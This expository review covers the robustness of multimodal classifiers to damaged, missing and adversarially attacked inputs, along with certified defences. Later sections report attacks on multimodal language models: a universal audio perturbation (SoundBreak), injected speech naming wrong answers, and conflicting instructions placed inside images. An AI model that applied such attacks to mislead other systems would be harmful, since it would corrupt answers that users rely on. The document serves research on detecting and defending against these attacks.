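Adding noise to an input is a different test from removing it, because a damaged camera still sends frames and the classifier has no flag marking them as unreliable. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) calls such sensors corrupted but present. The camera is still connected and synchronised, and its encoder still produces features of the expected shape, so the fusion step treats them like any others.

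A damaged picture can therefore do more harm than no picture, even if it still carries some information. Suppose the clip classifier adds the log odds from the sound and the picture, and the intact sound contributes 2 towards whichever label it favours. Without a picture, the classifier is right on 84% of clips. If the picture is pure noise, its contribution might be normally distributed across clips, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The noise then often outweighs the sound, and accuracy falls to 67%.

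With the same spread, a less damaged picture that would be right on 65% of clips by itself gives the classifier an accuracy of 78%, still below its accuracy without any picture. The picture helps only when it would be right by itself on about 75% of clips. These figures assume that the two inputs make independent errors. The damaged picture lowers accuracy because the classifier learned the picture's weight from intact clips and doesn't reduce it when the picture gets worse.

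### Damaged sound and damaged pictures

*RobustA* allows a direct comparison of damage with absence. Its testers took XD-Violence, a set of videos with and without violent events, and applied eight kinds of damage to the sound and eight to the picture. The detectors trained only on intact videos. The baseline, XDVioDet, joins the sound and picture embeddings. *RobustA*'s own method scores each modality separately and averages the scores, giving less weight to an input whose features look unlike those of intact videos. The measure is average precision, which is high when anomalous moments get higher scores than normal ones. With every test video affected, the results were:

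| Condition | Baseline | *RobustA*'s method |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs intact | 78.36 | 80.00 |
| Sound missing | 69.10 | 72.55 |
| Sound damaged, average of eight kinds | 65.94 | 68.56 |
| Sound damaged, worst kind | 63.07 (pitch shift) | 65.11 (bitrate) |
| Picture missing | 49.50 | 67.15 |
| Picture damaged, average of eight kinds | 65.61 | 72.36 |
| Picture damaged, worst kind | 52.47 (contrast) | 67.97 (fog) |

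In *RobustA*, all eight kinds of damaged sound did more harm than missing sound, for both detectors. Even the worst damage to the picture, however, did less harm than a missing picture. *RobustA* treats a missing input as the extreme case of corruption, but its results for sound contradict this.

Tests with only one input suggest why the two modalities differ. Without the picture, the baseline scored 49.50 on intact sound and an average of 25.50 on damaged sound, so damaged sound carried little useful information. Without the sound, it scored 69.17 on intact pictures and 55.16 on damaged ones. So a damaged picture was usually still more informative than intact sound, and including it helped.

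In the same tests, adding intact sound to a damaged picture raised the baseline's average from 55.16 to 65.61 and that of *RobustA*'s method from 59.18 to 72.36, so the sound made up for part of the damage. But when the sound was damaged instead, both detectors did worse than with the intact picture alone. The weighting in *RobustA*'s method therefore did not reduce the influence of bad sound enough.

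Whether damaged pictures or damaged sound does more harm also depends on the detector. The testers repeated the experiment on two other designs, with a mixture of all the kinds of damage. XDVioDet lost 6.9 points with damaged pictures and 11.2 with damaged sound. HyperVD lost 12.3 and 8.7, and RTFM lost 7.2 and 0.2. RTFM represents each piece of video with 2,048 numbers and each piece of sound with only 128, which may be why bad sound barely affected it. It probably lost so little because it hardly uses the sound, rather than because it can detect damage.

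The columns in *RobustA*'s results table, which run from 0% to 100%, show the share of test videos that are damaged, while the damage to each video stays the same. As the share rises, the average scores stay within 2 points of a straight line between the scores at 0% and 100%, which is about what one would expect from mixing intact and damaged videos. The experiment compares many kinds of damage, but it doesn't show whether any detector's score drops suddenly as damage becomes more severe.

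### Damage that grows worse

In *When Gradient Optimization Is Not Enough*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) vary the strength of the damage. They propose a geometric regulariser, a term added to the training loss that changes how embeddings are arranged. One part pushes the embeddings of different examples apart within each modality, so that they don't crowd into a small region. Another part pulls together the embeddings of the same example from different modalities, but only if they are further apart than a set distance.

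One study tested a classifier on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which actors express six emotions, and damaged either the sound or the picture at test time. The researchers added noise to the sound at several signal-to-noise ratios and masked parts of its spectrum using SpecAugment. For the picture, they dropped frames or covered a rectangle of varying size. In a separate series, they removed one input from a growing share of clips.

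Their other experiments use X-Fi, a model that recognises 55 human actions from three kinds of radio signal: millimetre-wave radar, Wi-Fi and readings from RFID tags. They hid a growing share of one input's features, removed segments of it at random, or added Gaussian noise:

noisy input = x + σ·s·ε

ε is a random number drawn from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The factor s adjusts for the signals' different scales, so the same σ adds comparable noise to each.

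Xia and colleagues publish the severity curves as plots without listing their values. They do list accuracy with intact inputs and with whole inputs absent, which gives reference points for reading the curves:

| Test | Inputs available | Baseline | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Sound and picture | 77.65% | 78.16% |
| CREMA-D | Picture only | 70.31% | 72.10% |
| CREMA-D | Sound only | 62.17% | 62.98% |
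| X-Fi | Radar, Wi-Fi and RFID | 90.09% | 91.01% |
| X-Fi | Radar and Wi-Fi | 89.92% | 90.74% |
| X-Fi | Radar and RFID | 83.76% | 85.84% |
| X-Fi | Wi-Fi and RFID | 67.49% | 67.95% |

On CREMA-D, for instance, a baseline whose accuracy fell below about 70% with noisy sound would do worse than its picture branch alone.

Xia and colleagues report that partly corrupted RFID readings can be more harmful than missing ones, and suggest that misleading, low-quality signals interfere with fusion. The table makes this plausible, because removing RFID lowers the baseline's accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. RFID alone gives 41.60% accuracy, but the other two inputs evidently supply nearly all the information it carries. Almost any visible drop in accuracy from corrupted RFID readings would therefore be larger than the drop from removing them. Removing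 radar lowers accuracy by 22.60 points, so a damaged radar signal would have to be very misleading to do more harm than a missing one.

The RFID finding seems to conflict with another claim in the same discussion, that accuracy always declines as the damage gets worse. If hiding all the RFID features were the same as removing the input, accuracy would have to rise again at the end of the curve. Both claims can be true if the model handles a fully masked input worse than an absent one. They can also both be true for Gaussian noise, because adding noise never amounts to removing the input.

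The evidence that the regulariser itself improves fault tolerance is mixed. Xia and colleagues report that performance declines more smoothly overall, with the largest gains on X-Fi when radar or Wi-Fi is moderately to severely damaged. On CREMA-D, they report an advantage under mild and moderate damage but claim only that the method remains competitive when damage is severe. Scores with an input removed also improve, but partly because the model performs better with intact inputs. The loss from removing Wi-Fi shrinks from 6.33 to 5.17 points, while the loss from removing radar grows slightly, from 22.60 to 23.06.

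### Cameras and laser scanners

Researchers have also tested how damaged sensors affect object detectors for self-driving cars. These detectors combine data from cameras and a laser scanner, and they have to locate each object as well as label it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), averaged over types of object.

MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that Beemelmanns and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies ten kinds of degradation. According to Thai and colleagues, its main lesson is that robustness depends strongly on the fusion strategy. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a fusion module designed to handle both missing and corrupted inputs. Other benchmarks damage data from the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C cover weather, sensor noise, motion and damage to individual objects, while nuScenes-R covers structured failures, such as losing the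 scanner.

Thai and colleagues compile nuScenes-R results for several detectors. They ran MoME themselves and took the other figures from earlier publications:

| Detector | Both sensors intact | Camera views dropped | Scanner narrowed to 120° | Scanner dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.9 | 35.0 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 38.3 |
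| UniTR | 70.5 | 60.4 | 22.4 | 0.1 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.2 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

Every detector's score drops far more when the scanner is lost than when camera views are lost. Three of them fail without the scanner, but MoME still scores 42.4, so the cameras do provide a good deal of usable information. TransFusion uses the scanner's data to select which parts of the image to process, so it has no basis for selecting them when that data is missing.

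A fusion model can score lower than a model using only the intact sensor, even when the damaged sensor still supplies good data. With the scanner narrowed to 120°, TransFusion, UniTR and SparseFusion scored between 20.3 and 24.0, while UniBEV, CMT and MoME scored higher with no scanner. These are different detectors, so the comparison shows what scores are possible without a scanner, but not how the first three would score if retrained on cameras alone.

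MoME gives a more extreme example within a single detector. Thai and colleagues tested it on crosstalk, in which the scanner registers false returns, for instance from another vehicle's laser. At the second of five severities, its score fell to 10.8, about 32 points below its score with the scanner dropped. MoME sends each candidate object to a camera expert, a scanner expert or a joint one, and was trained to handle sensor failures. It may rely on the cameras when the scanner is absent, but process crosstalk as genuine scanner data.

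This result needs independent confirmation before anyone generalises from it. BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and RoboFusion-L have published scores between 67 and 69 on the same kind of damage, averaged over all five severities. Crosstalk lowered the score of another detector, Focals Conv-F, by only 0.09 points on KITTI-C. MoME may have an unusual weakness, or something in the reproduction may have made the damage worse.

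Camera noise also lowered MoME's score more than dropping views did. MoME scored 63.2 with views dropped, 62.1 with Gaussian noise and 61.6 with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as *RobustA*'s results for sound.

It is less clear whether noise does more harm in the camera or in the scanner. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C apply Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise to each sensor in turn. Averaging the three gives these losses from the intact score:

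| Detector | Benchmark | Loss, noisy scanner | Loss, noisy cameras | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | KITTI-C | 8.8 | 1.6 | Earlier publications |
| LoGoNet | KITTI-C | 8.6 | 0.7 | Earlier publications |
| MVX-Net | KITTI-C | 2.6 | 6.3 | Thai and colleagues |
| Focals Conv-F | KITTI-C | 1.7 | 4.3 | Thai and colleagues |
| BEVFusion | nuScenes-C | 3.5 | 3.6 | Earlier publications |
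| DeepInteraction | nuScenes-C | 5.8 | 3.9 | Earlier publications |
| MoME | nuScenes-C | 0.8 | 7.6 | Thai and colleagues |

Camera noise reduced performance more than scanner noise in all three detectors that Thai and colleagues ran themselves. In the published results, scanner noise did more damage in three cases and about the same in the fourth. This difference could come from the detectors or, equally, from how the testers generated the noise. Thai and colleagues warn that methods of corrupting the data and severity levels differ between sources. Image noise and laser-scan noise also have no common unit, so even a consistent ranking would depend on the chosen scales.

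*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) tests damage to one type of sensor at a time. It damages all six camera views while the scanner stays clean, then does the reverse, using eight kinds of damage at three severities. *MambaFusion* (2026) notes that snow degrades both sensors, so snow is unsuitable for this comparison.

### From simulated noise to real faults

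All of these scores come from simulated damage, not from recordings made by a broken microphone, a dirty lens or a failing scanner. *RobustA* alters existing videos, Xia and colleagues add noise to stored signals or mask them, and the driving benchmarks modify recordings from working cars. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) simulates fog, snow, missing beams and low light in clean nuScenes data.

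Simulation is a better substitute for some faults than for others:

| Kind of damage | Examples | What the simulation may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Dropped frames, missing scanner beams | Little, if the real fault simply stops data arriving |
| Digital errors | Bit errors, changed bitrate | Bursts of errors on a real connection |
| Random noise | Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise | Regular patterns, such as a hum or stripes |
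| Weather and interference | Fog, snow, crosstalk | Physical effects missing from the model, such as water on the lens |

The results on missing beams and narrowed fields of view are therefore easier to apply to real equipment than those on fog or crosstalk. Where the damage enters the network also matters. Xia and colleagues mask some inputs after feature extraction, whereas a real fault passes through the encoder first and may change many features at once. SpecAugment and covered rectangles were developed to vary training data, not to model faults accurately.

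Simulated damage can show that a classifier does worse with a bad input than without it, but not how often this happens in use, because the severity levels aren't tied to measured fault rates. The importance of MoME's collapse under crosstalk, for example, depends on how often ordinary traffic produces interference that strong.

To test directly whether simulated damage affects a classifier the way a real fault does, a tester would record the same scenes with a faulty sensor and a working one side by side, artificially damage the good recording, and compare the classifier's errors on the two damaged versions. Similar average scores would not be enough, since the classifier could still fail on different clips in each version.

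## Experiments that attack one input

Noise and fog damage a picture without regard to its label. A single-source attack is damage chosen to make the classifier fail. Of all the small changes to one modality, it is the most harmful one, while the other modalities stay clean. If x₁ is the input under attack, x₂ and x₃ are the clean inputs, y is the right label and f is the classifier, the attacker looks for the change δ that gives the highest value of

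loss(f(x₁ + δ, x₂, x₃), y), with the size of δ at most ε

The loss is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. The budget ε keeps the change small, for example by limiting how much any pixel can change.

Attacking one input is the strictest test for changes within a size limit, because a classifier that keeps the right label under the worst such change also keeps it under all the others, including random noise. The other inputs are intact, so they can't be the reason for a failure. But the test doesn't cover a dead camera, which changes the picture by far more than the limit allows. Testers also can't try every change, so they search in small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. A better search might lower the accuracy further.

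*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) disputes the common belief that several inputs make a model more robust. Its theorem states that an attack on the sound or the picture alone can change the predicted label for at least one example in a dataset. Because the theorem guarantees only one such example, experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

### Two clean inputs against one bad one

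Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, ran what they believe was the first such experiment. They gave each model three inputs, so the two clean inputs outnumbered the attacked one. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of 39,596 clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, the model names the action (one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns) from video frames, motion and sound. On KITTI, it detects road users from a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map computed from stereo cameras. On CMU-MOSI, it judges whether a film review is positive or negative from text, sound and video.

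The attacks could change each value in a video frame by at most 8/256 of its range, or 16/256 on KITTI. The text attack replaced one word per sentence. The table shows results for models that fuse inputs by joining their embeddings and had ordinary training on clean data. The last column shows results for a separate model that never receives the attacked input.

| Task | Input attacked | All inputs clean | One input attacked | Other two inputs only |
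|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, verb accuracy | Picture | 59.0 | 0.1 | 55.8 |
| | Motion | 59.0 | 0.2 | 50.0 |
| | Sound | 59.0 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| KITTI, average precision for cars | Camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| | Laser depth map | 93.5 | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth map | 93.5 | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI, two-class accuracy | Sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
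| | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 |

An attack on the picture cut verb accuracy from 59.0% to 0.1%, although motion and sound were enough for 55.8%. A blind guess would be right 0.8% of the time if all 126 verbs were equally common. The bad input pushed the model away from the right label, so it did worse than guessing, as it also did on CMU-MOSI when the text was attacked.

Yang, Wei and colleagues found that their two-input model was far more vulnerable to attacks on sound than to attacks on the picture. They explain such failures by the model's preference for one input. That preference can't fully explain the results on EPIC-Kitchens, where attacking any one of the three inputs was enough to make the model fail.

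Averaging the scores of three separate models did no better, with verb accuracy of 0.3% to 0.4%. These are raw scores, taken before conversion to probabilities, so they have no upper limit. With averaging, unlike with a majority vote, an attack can therefore make one score extreme enough to outweigh those from the two clean inputs.

The fusion step is vulnerable even when an attack bypasses the encoder. When Yang, Lin and colleagues attacked an embedding directly, verb accuracy again fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%. They also prepared an attack on a single-input classifier, without using the fusion layers or the other two inputs, and the full model's verb accuracy still fell to between 0.5% and 1.5%. That classifier used the same encoder as the full model, so the attacker needed to know the encoder but not the fusion layers.

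More clean inputs can help if the network processes them separately. On UCF-101, a set of action videos, Yang, Lin and colleagues treated two to five frames of a video as separate inputs and attacked one. A model that processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs scored 46.9% with two frames and 67.0% with five, compared with 72% to 74% on clean frames. A model that joined the frames before processing them scored 16.3% with two frames and 22.5% with five. The researchers suggest that joining the frames early lets the attacked frame affect the features of the clean ones. Averaging may have failed on EPIC-Kitchens because a picture and a soundtrack are much less alike than frames of one video.

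### Missing information and misplaced trust

Yang, Lin and colleagues call the model with only the two clean inputs an oracle, because it represents a system that always knows which input is bad. Its score splits the loss in the same way as the unimodal baseline does in removal tests. For the attack on the picture in EPIC-Kitchens:

59.0 − 0.1 = (59.0 − 55.8) + (55.8 − 0.1)

The first bracket, 3.2 points, estimates how much accuracy the classifier loses by losing the picture's information. The other 55.7 points come from misplaced trust, since the clean inputs held enough information to avoid that loss. Misplaced trust accounts for at least 75% of the loss in all nine rows of the table, and for over 99% when the attack targets either KITTI depth map. Its share is lowest on CMU-MOSI when the attack targets the text or video, where the remaining inputs are a poorer substitute.

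The oracle's score is only an approximate ceiling, because it depends on how well the oracle was trained and because a weakly attacked input can still carry useful information. When the picture was altered by attacks prepared on single-input classifiers, one defended model scored 58.0%, above the oracle's 55.8%.

### Odd-one-out fusion

Because most of the loss comes from trusting the wrong input, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a model to find that input and leave it out. For a model with k inputs, their method works as follows:

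1. The encoders, already trained on clean data, turn each input into an embedding. Their weights stay fixed.
2. A small network, the detector, compares the embeddings and outputs k + 1 probabilities. There is one for each input being the bad one, and one for all inputs being clean.
3. The embeddings also go to k + 1 fusion branches. Each of the first k branches leaves out a different input, and the last branch uses them all.
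4. The model multiplies each branch's output by the matching probability and adds the results.

If oᵢ is a probability from the detector and eᵢ is the output of the matching branch, the fused result is

o₁·e₁ + o₂·e₂ + … + oₖ₊₁·eₖ₊₁

Suppose an attack alters the picture in EPIC-Kitchens, and the detector gives probabilities of 0.90 for a bad picture, 0.03 for bad motion, 0.02 for bad sound and 0.05 for no fault. The branch without the picture then gets 90% of the weight. The other three branches, which all use the picture, share the remaining 10%. If their outputs are extreme, even this share could change the label, so the detector has to identify the correct fault with high confidence.

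During training, the method computes a new attack on each input in turn, against the current version of the whole model, including the detector. The detector needs no hand-made labels, because the training program records which input it attacked. Training adjusts the detector and the fusion layers to identify the attacked input and give the right label, on both clean and attacked examples. On KITTI, this trains 6.8 million parameters and leaves the 201.1 million in the encoders fixed.

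The test attacks also made full use of the detector's weights. Such attacks, called adaptive, matter because a defence may work only against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

| Task | Input attacked | Detector correct | Odd-one-out fusion | Other two inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, verbs | Picture | 73.4% | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| | Motion | 88.6% | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| | Sound | 84.7% | 46.5 | 53.9 |
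| KITTI, cars | Camera image | 93.5% | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | Laser depth map | 98.2% | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth map | 98.0% | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI, two classes | Sound | 95.3% | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 91.2% | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 86.4% | 66.1 | 69.8 |

When the picture was attacked, odd-one-out fusion raised verb accuracy from 0.1% to 48.0%, and its scores were within 8 points of the oracle's in every row of the results table. With all inputs clean, it scored 61.5 on EPIC-Kitchens, 90.6 on KITTI and 82.0 on CMU-MOSI. It scored lower than ordinary fusion only on KITTI.

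Training on attacked examples was much less effective with other fusion layers. A learned gate scored 21.3% to 35.9% on verbs and 41.6 to 57.2 on cars. Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer scored 20.4% to 25.4% on verbs and less than 10 on cars. Even on clean inputs, it scored only 71.4 on cars.

### What the detector contributes

The detector was right more often when the inputs overlapped more. On KITTI, each input alone scored between 87.0 and 92.9 for cars, close to the 93.5 for all three. On EPIC-Kitchens, single inputs scored between 39.6% and 53.2% on verbs, against 59.0% for all three. This fits the theory, because motion and sound can reveal a false picture only if they carry information about what the picture should contain. But the datasets also differ in encoders and attack budgets, so varying the overlap within one dataset would be a better test.

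On EPIC-Kitchens, the detector was also wrong about a third of the clean clips. This did little harm, probably because leaving out one clean input lowers performance there by at most 9 points.

Yang, Lin and colleagues also tried a detector that compares the predictions of single-input models instead of their embeddings. It identified the attacked input in only 41.3% to 54.7% of EPIC-Kitchens clips, where chance is 25%. Conflicting predictions are therefore a weaker sign of a bad input than mismatched embeddings, which retain more of the context.

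A control with a random detector shows how much detection matters. On EPIC-Kitchens, verb accuracy with the random detector was 0.0% under every attack, and on KITTI the score for cars ranged from 1.1 to 17.9. But on CMU-MOSI, the random detector still gave 74.5% with the sound attacked, 61.7% with the video attacked and 63.0% with the text attacked. The trained detector did slightly worse for sound and better for the other two. More than half of the improvement on CMU-MOSI must therefore come from training the fusion layers on attacked examples, so of the three datasets, CMU-MOSI gives the weakest evidence that clean inputs can expose a bad one.

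Another CMU-MOSI result casts doubt on the attacks. When Yang, Lin and colleagues trained the whole model, including the encoders, on attacked examples, it scored 61.2% on clean inputs and between 69.9% and 74.4% on attacked ones. A true worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Either the attack failed to find the most harmful changes, or the model had learned to recognise traces of the attack. In both cases the reported accuracy under attack overstates the model's worst-case accuracy, and the same could be true of other defended models.

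The study covers only models with three or more inputs, since a mismatch between two inputs doesn't show which one is bad. It also treats the inputs as separate even though some share a source. Optical flow, the motion input in EPIC-Kitchens, comes from the video frames, and on KITTI both the camera image and the stereo depth map come from cameras. Someone who altered the scene in front of the camera could corrupt two of the three inputs at once.

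### Stronger attacks

An attacker who can make only limited changes does more damage by concentrating them on the most vulnerable input. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, estimate an input's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by how steeply the loss rises when they change. Their attack can change every input, but it becomes more like a single-source attack as more of the total change is made to one input.

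In tests on CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset with text, sound and video, video was the most vulnerable input. A model trained with a standard defence scored 61.7% when the attack spread its budget evenly and 53.6% when it concentrated the budget, so the even attack overstated the defence's performance by about 8 points.

Training only against attacks on the most vulnerable input can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. When Zhang and colleagues did this with four standard training methods, accuracy under an attack on all inputs fell by 1 to 4 points for three of them. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding that training against attacks on one channel could make a model more vulnerable through the others.

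Zhang and colleagues' own defence penalises a steep rise in the loss for each input. Against the concentrated attack, it raised the score from 53.6% to 58.2%. But they mostly attack features rather than raw pictures or sound, and the defence may not protect against attacks on raw inputs. One variant, which they advise against, scored between 72.8% and 75.8% under the feature attack, but between 2.8% and 29.5% under the raw-input attack. The recommended version scored between 39.3% and 53.7% under the raw-input attack with three of the training methods, and 9.6% with the fourth. The attack budgets for features and raw inputs aren't equivalent, and some altered inputs were outside the range of real data, so these figures show only that a test on features can't replace one on raw inputs.

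### Attacks on current models

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked the soundtrack of models that answer questions about videos, leaving the picture and the question unchanged. They used the same disturbance for every clip rather than computing one for each. On AVQA, a multiple-choice test, VideoLLaMA2's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. Its average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so a confidence threshold would miss most of the errors.

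The disturbance had about four times the power of the original soundtrack, with a reported signal-to-noise ratio of −6.2 decibels. A version aimed only at the audio encoder had about one and a half times the soundtrack's power and reduced accuracy to 11%. Hussain and colleagues' main results don't include a test with the sound removed, so we can't separate the effect of missing information from that of the model's reliance on bad sound, the way the oracle does. Even so, 3.9% is far below what guessing among a few options would give, so the sound must have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

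The evidence on newer models is weaker. Attacks computed for Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni changed only 5.1% and 4.4% of correct answers, but the method used changed 10.3% on VideoLLaMA2, where the best method changed 96.0%. The low figures may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than robust models. The finding that attacks rarely transfer between models has the same problem, because it also relied on the weak method. That finding gets better support from a comparison of embeddings, in which the encoder attack on VideoLLaMA2 changed that model's own sound embeddings more than those of the two Qwen models. This fits the results of Yang, Lin and colleagues, whose attacks transferred well between models with the same encoders.

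Searching for a worst-case change requires the model's weights, which companies don't publish for closed models. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler method, adding speech that names a wrong answer to the soundtrack. On questions about the picture in MMA-Bench, a test with 49 possible labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the spoken label in 0.15% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 0.76% and Qwen3-Omni-30B in 5.17%. On questions about the sound, the rates were 1.67%, 6.69% and 11.94%. All three models gave the spoken answer far more often on WorldSense, where the speech names one of the answer options. These results are only a lower limit on the harm that false sound can do, because nobody optimised the speech against the models.

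### Certified defences

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, because a better search might succeed. A certified defence proves that no change within a given limit can alter the label. Most certified defences for large models use randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common label. A small change to the input can affect only a limited share of the copies, so it can't overturn a large enough majority.

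*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) offers the first such defence designed for multimodal models. Each copy keeps a random selection of the elements in each modality. For emotion recognition on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors, a copy keeps 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio samples. When an attacker could change any 8 elements in each modality, MMCert guaranteed the right label for more than 40% of clips, while a method designed for single inputs guaranteed none. With 10 changes in each modality, MMCert also guaranteed none.

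The sudden drop to zero comes from the number of copies and doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. With 8 changes in each modality, about 68% of the copies contain no altered video frame and 90% contain no altered audio sample, so 61% contain neither. The attacker can change the votes of the other 39%. Since each changed vote can move from the right label to the runner-up, the right label needs a lead of 78 percentage points. With 10 changes, it needs 93. Wang and colleagues used only 100 copies per clip. At their confidence level, even a unanimous vote proves a share of only about 91%, or a lead of about 82 points, which is enough for 8 changes but not for 10.

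If the attacker can change only the 8 video frames, which make up 7% of the video, the required lead falls to 65 points. If the whole video is altered, every copy contains altered frames and the guarantee no longer holds. MMCert therefore protects against damage to a small part of an input, but it doesn't prove that intact sound can make up for a completely altered video.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify the robustness of LLaVA-Guard, a current vision-language model that labels combinations of text and image as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 memes whose text and image are each safe alone but unsafe together. The relevant information is synergistic, so neither input can correct the other, and the certificate can only limit the effect of small changes.

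Their method adds noise to the image and random words to the end of the text. They measure the size of an image change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They certified 38% of the examples for image changes of size up to 0.5 combined with three added tokens (words or parts of words), but almost none with five or more added tokens. Sampling in the style of MMCert certified none. The filter reports a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies look unsafe. This low threshold makes unsafe pairs easier to certify, but it may also cause false alarms on harmless pairs, which certified accuracy on unsafe pairs doesn't measure.

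For attacks on the image alone, the certified length averaged 3.99 over the 100 examples for which at least one of the methods gave a useful guarantee. A change of 8/256 to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a length of about 12, if the values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee would therefore cover only about a third of the distance available to an attack like the one on the EPIC-Kitchens frames.

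Certification is also slow. The method of Delattre and colleagues takes about 500 seconds per example with 10,000 copies on an H100 graphics processor. A faster version takes 44 seconds but reduces the average certified length from 2.07 to 1.55. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with little loss. With too few copies, however, even a unanimous vote can't prove the lead that a large budget requires.

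## Audits of large multimodal models given conflicting inputs

A multimodal large language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, answers free-form questions about text, pictures and, in some versions, sound. It acts as a classifier when a user attaches a clip and asks which instrument is playing. The removal experiments compared each classifier with a model trained only on the surviving input. No sound-only GPT-5 exists for this comparison, and outsiders can't train one because OpenAI keeps the model's data and weights closed. Testers therefore audit such models by building inputs with known right answers and recording the responses.

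The prompt can also determine which input the model follows. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes tests in which an image and a passage of text support different answers. Most open models rely more on the text when it comes after the image, and often shift towards the image when the order is reversed. A tester who tried only one order could conclude that a model favours text when it actually favours whichever input comes last. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), six models received two incompatible instructions, one typed and one written inside an image. They followed the typed instruction 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the one in the image, although all six nearly always obeyed an image instruction when it was the only one. The test used instructions, so it doesn't show that models would also rely more on a typed claim than on a photograph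 as evidence.

When inputs conflict, a model may use the intact input to correct the fault, or it may follow the faulty one. When an input is missing, the model may decline to answer, work from what remains, or invent the missing content. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these outcomes, because a model that invents the contents of a missing image sometimes still answers correctly.

### A separate answer from each input

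In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ask a model for one answer per modality before combining them. They tested GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini on three emotion datasets: MER, MELD (sitcom-style scenes) and IEMOCAP (acted conversations between two seated people). The model receives four queries: the transcript alone, a description of the voice alone, a description of a video frame alone, and all three together. For each query, it lists candidate emotions with a confidence from 1 to 100 and rates the quality of its data. The audit adds up the confidences for each emotion and picks the emotion with the highest total.

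Suppose the speaker is sad, and the four queries return these confidences:

| Query | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 60 | 20 |
| Video frame | 50 | 30 |
| Voice | 0 | 90 |
| All three | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 190 |

The combined answer is "angry". Without the voice query it would have been "sad", by 150 to 100. Zhang and colleagues call this modality sabotage, meaning that a confident error from one modality overrides the other evidence and makes the combined answer wrong.

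In their results, audio was the main saboteur and text contributed most to right answers. The rates behind this ranking are hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, the analysis counts "potential" sabotage, defined as any wrong answer that takes at least 70% of a modality's total confidence, whether or not the combined answer matches it. The caption to the rates describes errors that flip the combined answer, which would be a smaller group. Zhang and colleagues note that even a match between the two answers doesn't prove cause, because several modalities may support the same wrong label. Recomputing the total without the suspected modality, as in the example, would be a more direct check, as long as the tester also repeated the joint query without the voice description.

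The two models also received the voice and video only as text descriptions. Another model, Qwen-Audio, described the voice, and GPT-4 Vision described a single frame. An apparent audio error may therefore come from a poor description. The transcript comes from the same soundtrack as the voice, so a bad recording would damage two of the three inputs.

### Can stated confidence bear this use?

Compared with a single joint query, adding up confidences helped both models on only one dataset. On MELD, it raised accuracy from 27% to 36% for GPT-5-nano and from 30% to 45% for GPT-4o-mini. On MER, accuracy fell from 38% to 33% for GPT-5-nano and from 35% to 23% for GPT-4o-mini. On IEMOCAP, it rose from 28% to 29% for GPT-5-nano and fell from 28% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini.

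Giving less weight to modalities with low ratings changed accuracy by between −8 and +1 percentage points, whereas it should have improved accuracy if the models could judge the quality of their data. The 8-point loss was for GPT-5-nano on MELD, where it cancelled nearly all of the 9-point gain from adding up the confidences. These ratings would be of little use to a gate that relied on them to detect a broken microphone.

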